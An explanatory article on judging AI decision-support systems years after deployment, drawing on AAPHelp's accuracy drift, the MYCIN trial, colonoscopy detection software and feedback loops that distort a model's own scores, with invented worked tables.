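# Evaluating an AI decision-support system years after deployment: criteria, judges and independent human competence

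## Why an evaluation made at launch stops answering the question

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, a warning or a recommendation to a person, who makes the decision and can, at least in principle, overrule the software. A hospital may use one to suggest a diagnosis, a welfare office to point caseworkers to urgent files, a bank to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and a recruiter to sort applications.

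Testers usually evaluate a decision-support system around the time it goes into use, by running it on past cases with known answers and counting how often its output matches. This launch evaluation measures how well one version of the software did on one set of cases. Five or ten years later, the person responsible for the service needs to know whether the advice is still worth having, and by then the software, its users and their cases may all be different. Most of the measured evidence on this comes from medicine, so applying it to lending or recruitment is an inference, though much of it probably carries over.

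### What a launch evaluation measures

Every score needs an answer that counts as correct, which evaluators call the reference standard. For appendicitis, it is usually what the surgeon and pathologist find, and for a loan, whether the borrower repaid. A rejected job applicant has no reference standard, because nobody sees how that person would have done the job.

A small invented example makes the usual measures easier to follow. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients with abdominal pain a probability of appendicitis, and the hospital later finds out who had it.

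| Probability the system gave | Patients | Had appendicitis | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 60% | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects. A sensitivity figure means very little without the threshold at which the system issues a warning. If the system warns at 60% or above, it detects 130 of the 200 patients with appendicitis, a sensitivity of 65%, and raises 70 false alarms. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 20%, sensitivity rises to 85% and false alarms rise to 230.

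Discrimination is how well the system ranks patients who have the disease above those who don't. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often the system gives a randomly chosen patient with appendicitis a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Here the AUC is 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the 200 patients given a 20% probability, 40 (exactly 20%) had appendicitis, and the other rows also match exactly, though no real system is calibrated this perfectly. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If the software halved every probability, its ranking and its AUC of 0.84 would stay the same, but appendicitis would occur twice as often as it predicted.

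All of these figures depend on which patients are in the table. Suppose the software stays the same, but after some years the doctors stop consulting it about patients in the top and bottom rows because they find those cases obvious, leaving only the 350 patients in the middle. The AUC drops from 0.84 to 0.71, and the share of patients for whom the likelier answer is right drops from 86% to 71%. Calibration stays perfect, and sensitivity at the 60% threshold rises slightly, to 69%.

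### AAPHelp in Leeds and elsewhere

Something like this seems to have happened to AAPHelp, a program for finding the cause of acute abdominal pain that a team under the surgeon Tim de Dombal developed at the University of Leeds. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how a doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a structured paper form, and the program used the entries to list possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The first version ran on a 4.7-tonne computer and could take 20 minutes.

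The program used a naive Bayes classifier, which is mostly counting. It started with how common each disease was among past patients. For every finding on the form, it multiplied that figure by how often patients with the disease had the finding, then scaled the results to add up to 100%. The method is called "naive" because it treats findings as unrelated to each other among patients with the same disease. The counts came from 600 Leeds patients with 42 items recorded for each, according to the physician Adam Rodman in *Bedside Rounds*, his podcast on medical history. Appendicitis accounted for 16% of these patients, but for 60% of those whose pain began in the lower right of the abdomen. The program did far worse when de Dombal reran it with probabilities that surgeons had estimated from experience, so its strength lay in the counts, which described patients in Leeds.

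In its early test in Leeds, the program named the right diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, Rodman reports, compared with 79.6% for the senior surgeons, 77% for the residents and 72% for the interns. The complaint suited this kind of test because many patients went on to have an operation, after which the diagnosis could be checked against a pathologist's report. For patients who got better without one, the recovery itself gave some indication of the diagnosis.

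In 1976 de Dombal's group tried the program with researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, and its accuracy fell to 65%. Lilford's *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning* attributes the drop to a different mix of ages, sexes and referral patterns. A 2024 article by Lea and Jones in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted at length in A Country Doctor's *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, gives more detail. Pancreatitis took different forms in Leeds and Copenhagen, possibly because of drinking habits. The Leeds data left out patients with urinary stones or infected fallopian tubes, who took another route through the hospital, while the Copenhagen data included them. Danes and Yorkshiremen also described their pain differently. Each difference made some of the Leeds counts wrong for Denmark.

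The Copenhagen result fits a wider pattern. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) pooled 32 studies of such tools' accuracy and compared them by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a warning among patients with the disease divided by the odds among patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the site where the tool was developed as in tests at independent centres. In the invented table, the ratio at the 60% threshold is about 19. Dividing it by eight, with the false-alarm rate unchanged, would lower sensitivity from 65% to about 18%. The review compared different studies and tools, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any one tool would lose at a new site.

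De Dombal's group responded with more varied data. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial of the program covering 16,737 patients in eight British hospitals. By then, the program drew on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards.

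To measure how much of the improvement came from the computer, the researchers divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the structured paper form alone and to 64.8% with the form and computer together, so more than half of that gain came with the form. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged 68% or more. In Adams and colleagues' regression, the form and the computer contributed about equally. Wong and colleagues interpreted the same trial as showing that changes in clinical process, including disciplined data collection, did more than the computer's advice.

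### What happened over fifteen years

The figures now cited for AAPHelp come from *Audit of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain in accident and emergency departments* (Stonebridge, Freeland and colleagues, 1992), which reviewed the program's use at a Scottish hospital. According to Wong and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years. It was more accurate than all the doctors at the start but less accurate than the average resident by the end, while the residents' average accuracy stayed stable. Wong and colleagues call this one of the first known examples of drift, a change in a system's performance over time because the system, its users or the cases have changed.

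The cause of the fall in accuracy is less certain. Susan Clamp, one of the original AAPHelp researchers and a co-author of Wong's, recalls that users tended to stop entering the "obvious" patients, which left the program with the hard ones. Her observation is unpublished, but doctors in the 1986 trial also skipped some cases as obvious. The program was right in 68.2% of the cases they entered, and including the skipped ones raised that only a couple of points, to just over 70%. For selection alone to explain a fall of 23 points, it would have had to be much heavier in Scotland. The program's accuracy also can't be fairly compared with the residents' stable average if the residents' figure covers all their patients and the program's covers only the difficult ones.

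Other Scottish results suggest that selection over time is not the only reason a program's accuracy can be low. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a Bayesian program for acute abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48–59% of cases, an amended version in 56–62%, and the doctors in a constant 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing the condition. A program can evidently score in the fifties because of where it is used as well as how old it is, and an audit with only a yearly accuracy figure can't separate the two causes.

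The doctors' performance also changed. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) describes giving a simpler version of the Leeds system to staff who had never used it. The clinicians' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% within five months, then fell back towards the old level once the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback. *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital* (McAdam, Brock and colleagues, 1990) also reports that junior doctors' accuracy rose by 10 to 15% compared with a baseline year in which they had worked unaided. An evaluator who compared the program with the doctors after the five months in the 1975 study would have found a smaller advantage for the program than at the start, partly because the program had helped the doctors improve.

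Patients' results also changed. In the 1986 trial, the share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and at three large sites the share of patients with non-specific pain whom doctors admitted fell from 40.9% to 26.3%. These changes were presumably good for patients, but there is no specimen for a pathologist to examine when a patient is sent home, so the reference standard for that patient becomes a discharge diagnosis.

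AAPHelp's history includes three kinds of change. The system and its cases change as developers revise the software and users choose which cases to enter. The outcomes change because advice that alters what people do also alters the results evaluators later use to score it. The judges change because experts who work with a system may learn from it or lose skills they no longer practise.

### The questions an evaluator has to answer

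Whether a system is doing well depends on what is measured. In the 1986 trial, the first doctors' accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points, while deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.34). A report based only on accuracy would have differed from one based only on deaths. Evaluators therefore have to choose the measure first, because it determines what data they need to collect.

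The result of an evaluation also depends on what the system is compared with. Adams and colleagues set their main results against the period before installation, when doctors had neither the program nor the form. Liu and colleagues found only one study of the effect on patients that met their standards, a randomised trial with 5,193 patients. Doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8% of patients and doctors with some form of decision support admitted 34.2–38.5%, but there was no evidence of a difference in burst appendices or in operations that found nothing. This makes the large drop in burst appendices reported in 1986 look less certain. A hospital that already uses a good paper form needs to know what the program adds to the form, which is less than the combined effect of both.

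The result of an evaluation can depend on who judges. In Liu and colleagues' review, developers who tested their own tool reported a diagnostic odds ratio three times as high as independent evaluators did. Independent judges can also differ from one another. In *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* (2025), three expert endoscopists reviewed small bowel polyps that a present-day system had already classified, without seeing one another's verdicts, and the researchers checked those verdicts against pathology. Among the polyps that each expert felt sure about, the three recognised 98.2%, 97.3% and 88.9% of the adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. A hospital that relied on the third expert alone would fairly often have marked the system wrong when it was right.

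How often the program is tested matters. A test in the first year at the Scottish hospital would have ranked it above every doctor, and a test in the fifteenth would have ranked it below the average resident. From those two tests alone, nobody could have known when the program's advice became worse than the doctors' own judgement, or how many patients they had seen with that worse advice before the second test.

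The last question is what power the evaluator has to act. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain on trial in 1987. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that only two still used it routinely after twelve months. A more deliberate way to end the system would have been to follow the advice in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review that credited much of the benefit to structured forms and some to feedback, and urged future work on those instead of the computer. Liu and colleagues later estimated, under stated assumptions, that a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer-based tool. Such a finding is useful only to someone with the authority to remove the computer and keep the form.

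## Deciding what counts as doing well

Whoever has the authority to keep or remove a system also needs a rule for deciding which to do. An evaluator can ask how often the system agrees with experts, how often it is right, whether its users make better decisions, and whether the people affected end up better off. A favorable answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a favorable answer to the next, and each question usually takes longer and costs more to answer than the one before.

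| Criterion | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | The advice is close to what respected practitioners would give | Whether those practitioners are right |
| Accuracy against an outcome that no judge decides, such as a bacterial culture or a repaid loan | The advice matches what turned out to be true | Whether anyone followed the advice, or gained from it |
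| Better decisions by users | People choose better with the system than without it | Whether the better choices change anything that matters to the people affected |
| Better results for the people affected | Fewer deaths, cancers or evictions, for example | Whether the system was the cause, unless there was a fair comparison |

### Agreement with experts

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. An evaluation on blood infections was hard to interpret because it wasn't blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In a trial on meningitis, the team hid the program's recommendations among those of human prescribers. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes this trial in detail.

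A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN worked from a written summary of each case up to the point of treatment. Five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had received served as a tenth prescription.

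The judges were eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis. They wrote their own recommendation for each case, then rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a uniform format. Nobody had told them that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

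| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
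| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but over ten cases it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The safer conclusion is that it did about as well as the Stanford specialists, three of whom would have qualified as judges themselves.

The last column scores prescribers by whether their treatment would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible, which puts them in a different order from the judges' ratings. Specialist 5 never missed a pathogen, yet the judges accepted well under half of that specialist's prescriptions. Specialist 1 missed one and came second in the ratings. The treating doctors never missed one either, but this was partly because they gave several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or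 none would have been enough. Scoring prescribers only on pathogens covered would favour whoever prescribes the most drugs.

The judges also disagreed with one another. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In all three cases where MYCIN's recommendation did not get approval from a majority of the judges, it was penicillin alone, and the study's own check found that this covered the organism each time. The judges who wanted a second drug may have expected the same bacteria but been less willing to risk being wrong. The ratings don't show whether the judges disagreed about the disease or about how much caution it called for.

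Even when experts agree, scoring a system by how often it matches them limits the score of a system that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 cases out of 100. A system that is right every time agrees with the expert only in those 80 cases, so it scores 80%. A system can score higher only by sharing some of the expert's mistakes, and one that copies every answer scores 100% while being right only 80% of the time. In general, if the system is right with probability *s*, the expert with probability *e*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability *se* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*). With this expert, a system that is right 95% of the time would score 77%.

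A panel raises this ceiling somewhat. If three such experts make unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict is correct about 90% of the time. A panel doesn't correct mistakes that all three share, for instance because they trained on the same textbook.

Written guidelines have a similar problem. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a list of measures for clinical decision support, suggests that at least 90% of a system's output should match specialty guidelines. That would catch a lot of bad advice, but it would also penalise a system that is ahead of the guidelines, as MYCIN was for one patient in the trial, when the dosing needed had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals.

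Agreement with experts is still worth measuring. The MYCIN judges clearly distinguished the student from the specialists, so the method can keep a poor system from reaching patients, and in some fields no better standard ever becomes available. But in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper on testing AI in everyday use, Schwartz and Waters (2026) warn that experts who label outputs out of context may not predict what happens in practice. MYCIN's judges read summaries on paper, and Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program and whether patients would benefit.

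### Right answers and better decisions

When the correct answer eventually becomes known, an evaluator can compare the system's advice with it instead of relying on experts. This removes the ceiling on scores, so a perfect system can score 100%. The method only works for cases that have a reference standard, and it doesn't measure whether users ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

A system's performance on its own can differ greatly from that of the people using it. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), a philosophical article on medical expertise, cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to a large language model did not do significantly better than those with only conventional resources, although the model on its own outperformed both groups. An evaluation of the model's answers alone would have predicted a benefit that the physicians didn't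 get. By contrast, doctors did make more correct diagnoses once they had AAPHelp, though the paper form accounted for much of the gain.

To measure users' decisions, the evaluator has to score what people decide with and without the system on comparable cases. Usage logs are a poor substitute. CHAI recommends tracking how often clinicians reject a recommendation because they think it is unsafe. This helps find dangerous advice, but a low rejection rate could mean either that the advice is good or that users have stopped checking it. Schwartz and Waters add that even a correct output may need so much verification or rework that the user saves no time.

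### Polyps found and cancers prevented

Better decisions may not produce better results, and colonoscopy is probably the best-studied case of this uncertainty. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Detection software highlights suspicious areas on the screen, and the endoscopist decides what to do about them. Most trials judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp. Evaluators use this rate as a surrogate measure because it is available sooner than the result that matters, which is fewer people getting bowel cancer or dying of it.

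Researchers have a good reason to measure detection rates, because a trial that counted later cancers would have to be very large. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, put the rate of cancers that appear after a colonoscopy at about one per 1,000 patients per year. By a standard sample-size calculation (80% power, 5% significance), a trial would need roughly 630 of these cancers to detect a one-fifth reduction, which means following about 70,000 patients for ten years. For comparison, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials of detection rates, with 38,986 patients in total.

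Evidence also supports using the detection rate as a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues report that each one-percentage-point rise in the rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early trial of 685 patients in which software raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the 3% relationship held for each extra point, the risk of later cancer would fall by about 35%.

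The relationship may not hold when software raises the detection rate. It comes from population studies of colonoscopy, where an endoscopist with a high detection rate probably inspects the whole bowel carefully and so finds dangerous growths along with harmless ones. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas that would rarely have become cancer. In the trial of 685 patients, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. In another early trial, with 1,058 patients, endoscopists found 185 adenomas under 5 mm with software and 102 without it. For adenomas over 5 mm, the counts were 77 and 58, a difference that could be due to chance.

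Later trials have mostly strengthened the doubt. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two randomised trials in people whose stool test had found traces of blood, a group with more dangerous growths than average. In both trials, endoscopists using the software found more small or low-risk lesions but no more advanced growths, the kind most closely linked to later cancer. These endoscopists already had high detection rates, which may have left little room to improve. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants in which detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup. That increase came mainly from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up colonoscopies. *Artificial intelligence assisted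 colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with ten experienced examiners, found no significant difference even in the surrogate, the detection rate, which was 34.5% with software and 32.9% without.

Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed 52 studies and found no data on later cancers or deaths. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, no randomised trial has yet demonstrated a reduction in either. Puig and Pellisé point to ACCEPT, a large ongoing study that may show whether the extra detection prevents cancer. Until then, a hospital can truthfully report that the software helps many endoscopists find adenomas, but it can't say whether the software prevents cancer.

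Breast screening research has come closer to measuring the outcome that matters. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse but leaves open whether it is better. Interval cancers are still a surrogate for deaths, though a much closer one than the number of suspicious spots on a scan.

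### Cost, and who bears the errors

Whichever criterion an evaluator chooses, the cost of a system includes the work its advice creates as well as the licence. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which endoscopists using detection software removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which rarely become cancer. Each removal takes time and carries a small risk. Puig and Pellisé cite simulations in which widespread use substantially increases the number of follow-up colonoscopies. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends mostly on how many cancers the software prevents, which nobody has measured.

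The other question is which people the errors affect, because an average can hide a group that the system serves badly. If a system detects 92% of true cases among nine-tenths of patients and 72% among the remaining tenth, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Many colonoscopy trials left out people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. For this reason, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance for England's health service, limits the use of these systems in such patients to research. Downes and colleagues include one retrospective study in inflammatory bowel disease that found a lower detection rate with software (a ratio of 0.62), but they caution that its design may explain the result.

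CHAI recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and insurance status, but sets no benchmark for how large a gap is acceptable. It gives "no specific benchmark" for six of its ten measures. That's reasonable for a national list, since the right figure depends on the service, but someone local then has to choose one.

### What a missed case is worth

The invented appendicitis example shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose doctors working without the system miss 40 of the 200 patients with appendicitis and raise 160 false alarms, and the hospital has decided that one missed case is as bad as ten false alarms.

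| | Missed cases | False alarms | Right answers | Total cost, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 40 | 160 | 800 (80%) | 560 |
| System, warning at 60% | 70 | 70 | 860 (86%) | 770 |
| System, warning at 20% | 30 | 230 | 740 (74%) | 530 |

If the criterion is the share of right answers, the system with the 60% threshold passes easily, at 86% against the doctors' 80%. If each missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, the system fails, because its errors are equivalent to 770 false alarms and the doctors' to 560. The system misses 30 more cases than the doctors and raises 90 fewer false alarms, so it does worse than they do when a missed case counts as more than three false alarms. With the threshold lowered to 20%, the system gives fewer right answers than the doctors but does slightly less harm under the ten-to-one weighting.

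The threshold for a warning also depends on how much weight a missed case gets relative to a false alarm. If a missed appendicitis counts as much as ten false alarms, and a patient has appendicitis with probability *p*, the expected harm is 10*p* without a warning and 1 − *p* with one. A warning is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. In this example, that means warning about everyone except the patients given 5%. Decision-curve analysis repeats this kind of calculation over a range of weights, so that people who disagree about the weight can see whether their disagreement affects the choice. *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening* suggests using it to compare thresholds for referring people for further tests, but cautions that results from patients with symptoms may not apply to people without any.

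How many cases the system missed is a question of fact, which a clerk, a pathologist or a piece of software can answer and someone else can check. What happens to patients after a missed appendicitis is also a question of fact, and the answer should inform how heavily a missed case is weighted against a false alarm. But data alone cannot settle how many unnecessary operations are worth accepting to prevent one burst appendix. That is a choice between harms to different people, and someone must be entitled to make it. An evaluator who reports only the share of right answers still makes that choice, because this measure counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

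Who should decide how much weight each kind of error gets depends on who the errors harm. In a hospital, it might be a clinical board that includes patients. A bank has a conflict of interest, because it loses money when it misses a bad borrower, while a false alarm mostly hurts the applicant it turns away. If the bank alone sets the weights, it will probably give too little to false alarms. A welfare office that flags claims for fraud has much the same problem, so a legislature or a regulator has a better claim to set the weights than the office or its software supplier.

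Official bodies make such choices in colonoscopy too. According to Puig and Pellisé, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy issued a weak recommendation in favour of detection software in 2025, after considering trials, simulations, and patients' values and preferences. Downes and colleagues describe the guidance from different bodies as mixed. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the evidence each body had, but two bodies could agree on every figure and still differ on whether possibly preventing a few cancers is worth many extra colonoscopies.

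### When the definition changes

A criterion can also change in meaning while its name stays the same. Germenis argues that in precision medicine, which sorts patients by molecular and computational differences, software helps to create the categories that doctors then treat. Risk scores and computed subgroups become conditions to treat, sometimes before the patient has any symptoms. The grouping that best predicts who will respond to a drug may not be the one that best explains the symptoms. Germenis makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often this happens, but if it does happen, an evaluation could end up judging software against categories the software helped to create.

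Suppose 100 patients a year meet the old definition of a disease and 20 of them die, a survival rate of 80%. A system then identifies 50 more people with a mild form that would never have harmed them, and doctors record them under the same diagnosis. If the same 20 people die, the survival rate rises to 87% (130 out of 150), even though nobody has lived any longer. Sensitivity can change in the same way, because it depends on what counts as a true case.

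A milder version of this may already be happening in colonoscopy. When software helps endoscopists find more tiny adenomas, more people are recorded as adenoma patients and return for follow-up. The written definition of an adenoma is the same, but the typical patient in that group is at lower risk than before. Categories can matter just as much when software classifies polyps. Downes and colleagues note that studies of this function often counted sessile serrated lesions as harmless, so a system that dismissed one would have been scored as correct, even though these flat, easily missed growths can turn into cancer.

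Evaluators can't stop medical definitions from changing, but they can write down the definition in force at the start and keep the raw material, such as images, tissue slides and laboratory values. Somebody can then classify old cases by the new definition and new cases by the old one. If the system's results improve only under the new definition, the improvement probably comes from the relabelling.

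### Writing the criteria down

All of these choices are easier to make honestly before the results are known. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. The software correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease and 90.7% of people without it, meeting targets set in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration. If the targets had been set afterwards, nobody could have known whether the software was good enough or the targets had been chosen to fit its results.

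NICE's colonoscopy guidance, published in March 2026, is an example of criteria for a system already in use. It allows six detection systems for four years on condition that their manufacturers collect evidence on adenoma detection by type and size of polyp, cancers after colonoscopy, and changes in patients' treatment. NICE will check progress every year, may revise or withdraw the guidance if the companies don't comply, and will review the evidence at the end of the four years. NICE's earlier draft *Evidence generation plan* (2025) listed "no evidence" on cancers after colonoscopy for all five systems it covered.

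The four years may be too short to measure the effect on cancer, the outcome that matters most. Zhang and colleagues say that a polyp typically takes five to ten years to become a cancer, so most cancers found in a four-year study will have formed, or nearly formed, before it began. NICE acknowledged in its consultation that data collection would have to run long enough to produce useful cancer figures.

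A single hospital needs something shorter, but it should cover the same ground. An invented statement for an endoscopy unit might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Endoscopists find more advanced adenomas with the software than without it |
| Measure | Share of colonoscopies with at least one advanced adenoma, confirmed by a pathologist under the definition in force on 1 January 2027; results also reported separately by age, sex and bowel condition |
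| Threshold | At least three percentage points higher with the software, and no more than five harmless polyps removed for each additional patient found to have an advanced adenoma |
| Date | 1 January 2029, then every two years; cancer registry figures added in 2032 and 2037 |
| Who may amend it | The hospital's clinical board, including its patient members, but not the supplier or the team that bought the software |

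The threshold has to be one the unit can test. If endoscopists find an advanced adenoma in 10% of colonoscopies without the software, detecting a rise of three percentage points takes about 1,800 colonoscopies in each group. Detecting a rise of one point takes nearly 15,000, so the unit would probably have to join with other hospitals. The limit of five harmless polyps is a judgment about a trade-off rather than a finding, so the statement should record who chose it and why.

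The rule about amendments matters because there will be good reasons to change the criteria over ten years. Pathologists may redefine an advanced adenoma, or a trial may show that a different measure predicts cancer better. The board should record the date and reason for each change, and publish the next results under both the old and new criteria. If the board changes the criteria after seeing disappointing results, readers can then check whether the system would have failed under the old ones.

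## When the system changes the outcomes it is judged by

Even if a hospital doesn't change its criteria, its scores can mislead because a system's advice can alter the outcomes used to score it. In this feedback loop, the system predicts that a patient has a high risk of some event, and a doctor responds by starting or withholding a treatment, which changes how likely the event is. An evaluator who then compares the prediction with what happened scores the system partly on the effects of its own advice.

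In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's distinction between predictions that affect what they predict and those that do not. A forecast of rain has no influence on the rain, but a forecast that oil will cost more next week can prompt people to buy oil, which raises the price. Most predictions in intensive care are like the oil forecast, because doctors use them to choose treatments.

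Diagnosis is more like weather forecasting, because the prediction doesn't change what is being predicted. A patient's appendix is already inflamed or healthy when a program like AAPHelp lists its probabilities. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) assume in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that a prediction leaves the true answer unchanged, and suggest that this may hold for diagnostic tasks in which someone can check the answer later. The same software can change one outcome it is judged by and leave another unchanged. Polyp-detection software doesn't change whether a growth is an adenoma, but if it works, it changes whether the patient later gets cancer.

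### A system that looks worse because it works

Suppose a system estimates that 100 of 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of a serious complication and that the other 900 have a 5% risk. Both estimates are correct as long as nobody acts on them. Doctors then give the 100 high-risk patients a treatment that halves their risk.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
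| Complications among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the 900 unflagged | 45 | 45 |
| All complications | 85 | 65 |
| Share of flagged patients with a complication | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% (40 of 85) | 31% (20 of 65) |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

When twenty patients avoid a complication, the system's scores get worse. It seems to overestimate the flagged patients' risk by a factor of two and to miss more than two-thirds of the complications. The AUC also falls, because with only two risk levels it is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the complication whom the system left unflagged).

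An evaluator who arrives years later sees only the right-hand column and perhaps a report from the launch. A weaker system would produce the same column if its flagged patients had a true risk of 20% and the doctors did nothing useful for them. The hospital should keep the system that prevents 20 complications and might well drop the weaker one, but it can't tell from these figures which one it has.

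The scores get worse as the treatment gets better. If the treatment prevented every complication among the flagged patients, sensitivity would be zero and the AUC would be 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect with a published model that runs on hospital records. They simulated doctors treating a proportion of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and the treatment preventing a proportion of the bad outcomes. As both proportions approached 100%, the unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. No real treatment works every time, so a hospital should expect a smaller fall.

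Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this might happen with an alarm for septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. When the model predicts low blood pressure within six hours, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that when staff follow the advice closely and the model still seems inaccurate, the poor score could be a sign of success and a reason to use the model more widely.

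### A system that looks better because it does harm

A loop can also protect a system that harms patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example about palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and a medical centre wants to limit it to the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them.

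Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The paper's 2023 preprint sets out the example formally and assumes that slow-growing tumours don't respond at all. Under that assumption, the centre treats only the patients who get no benefit.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 in the fast-growing group do. Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

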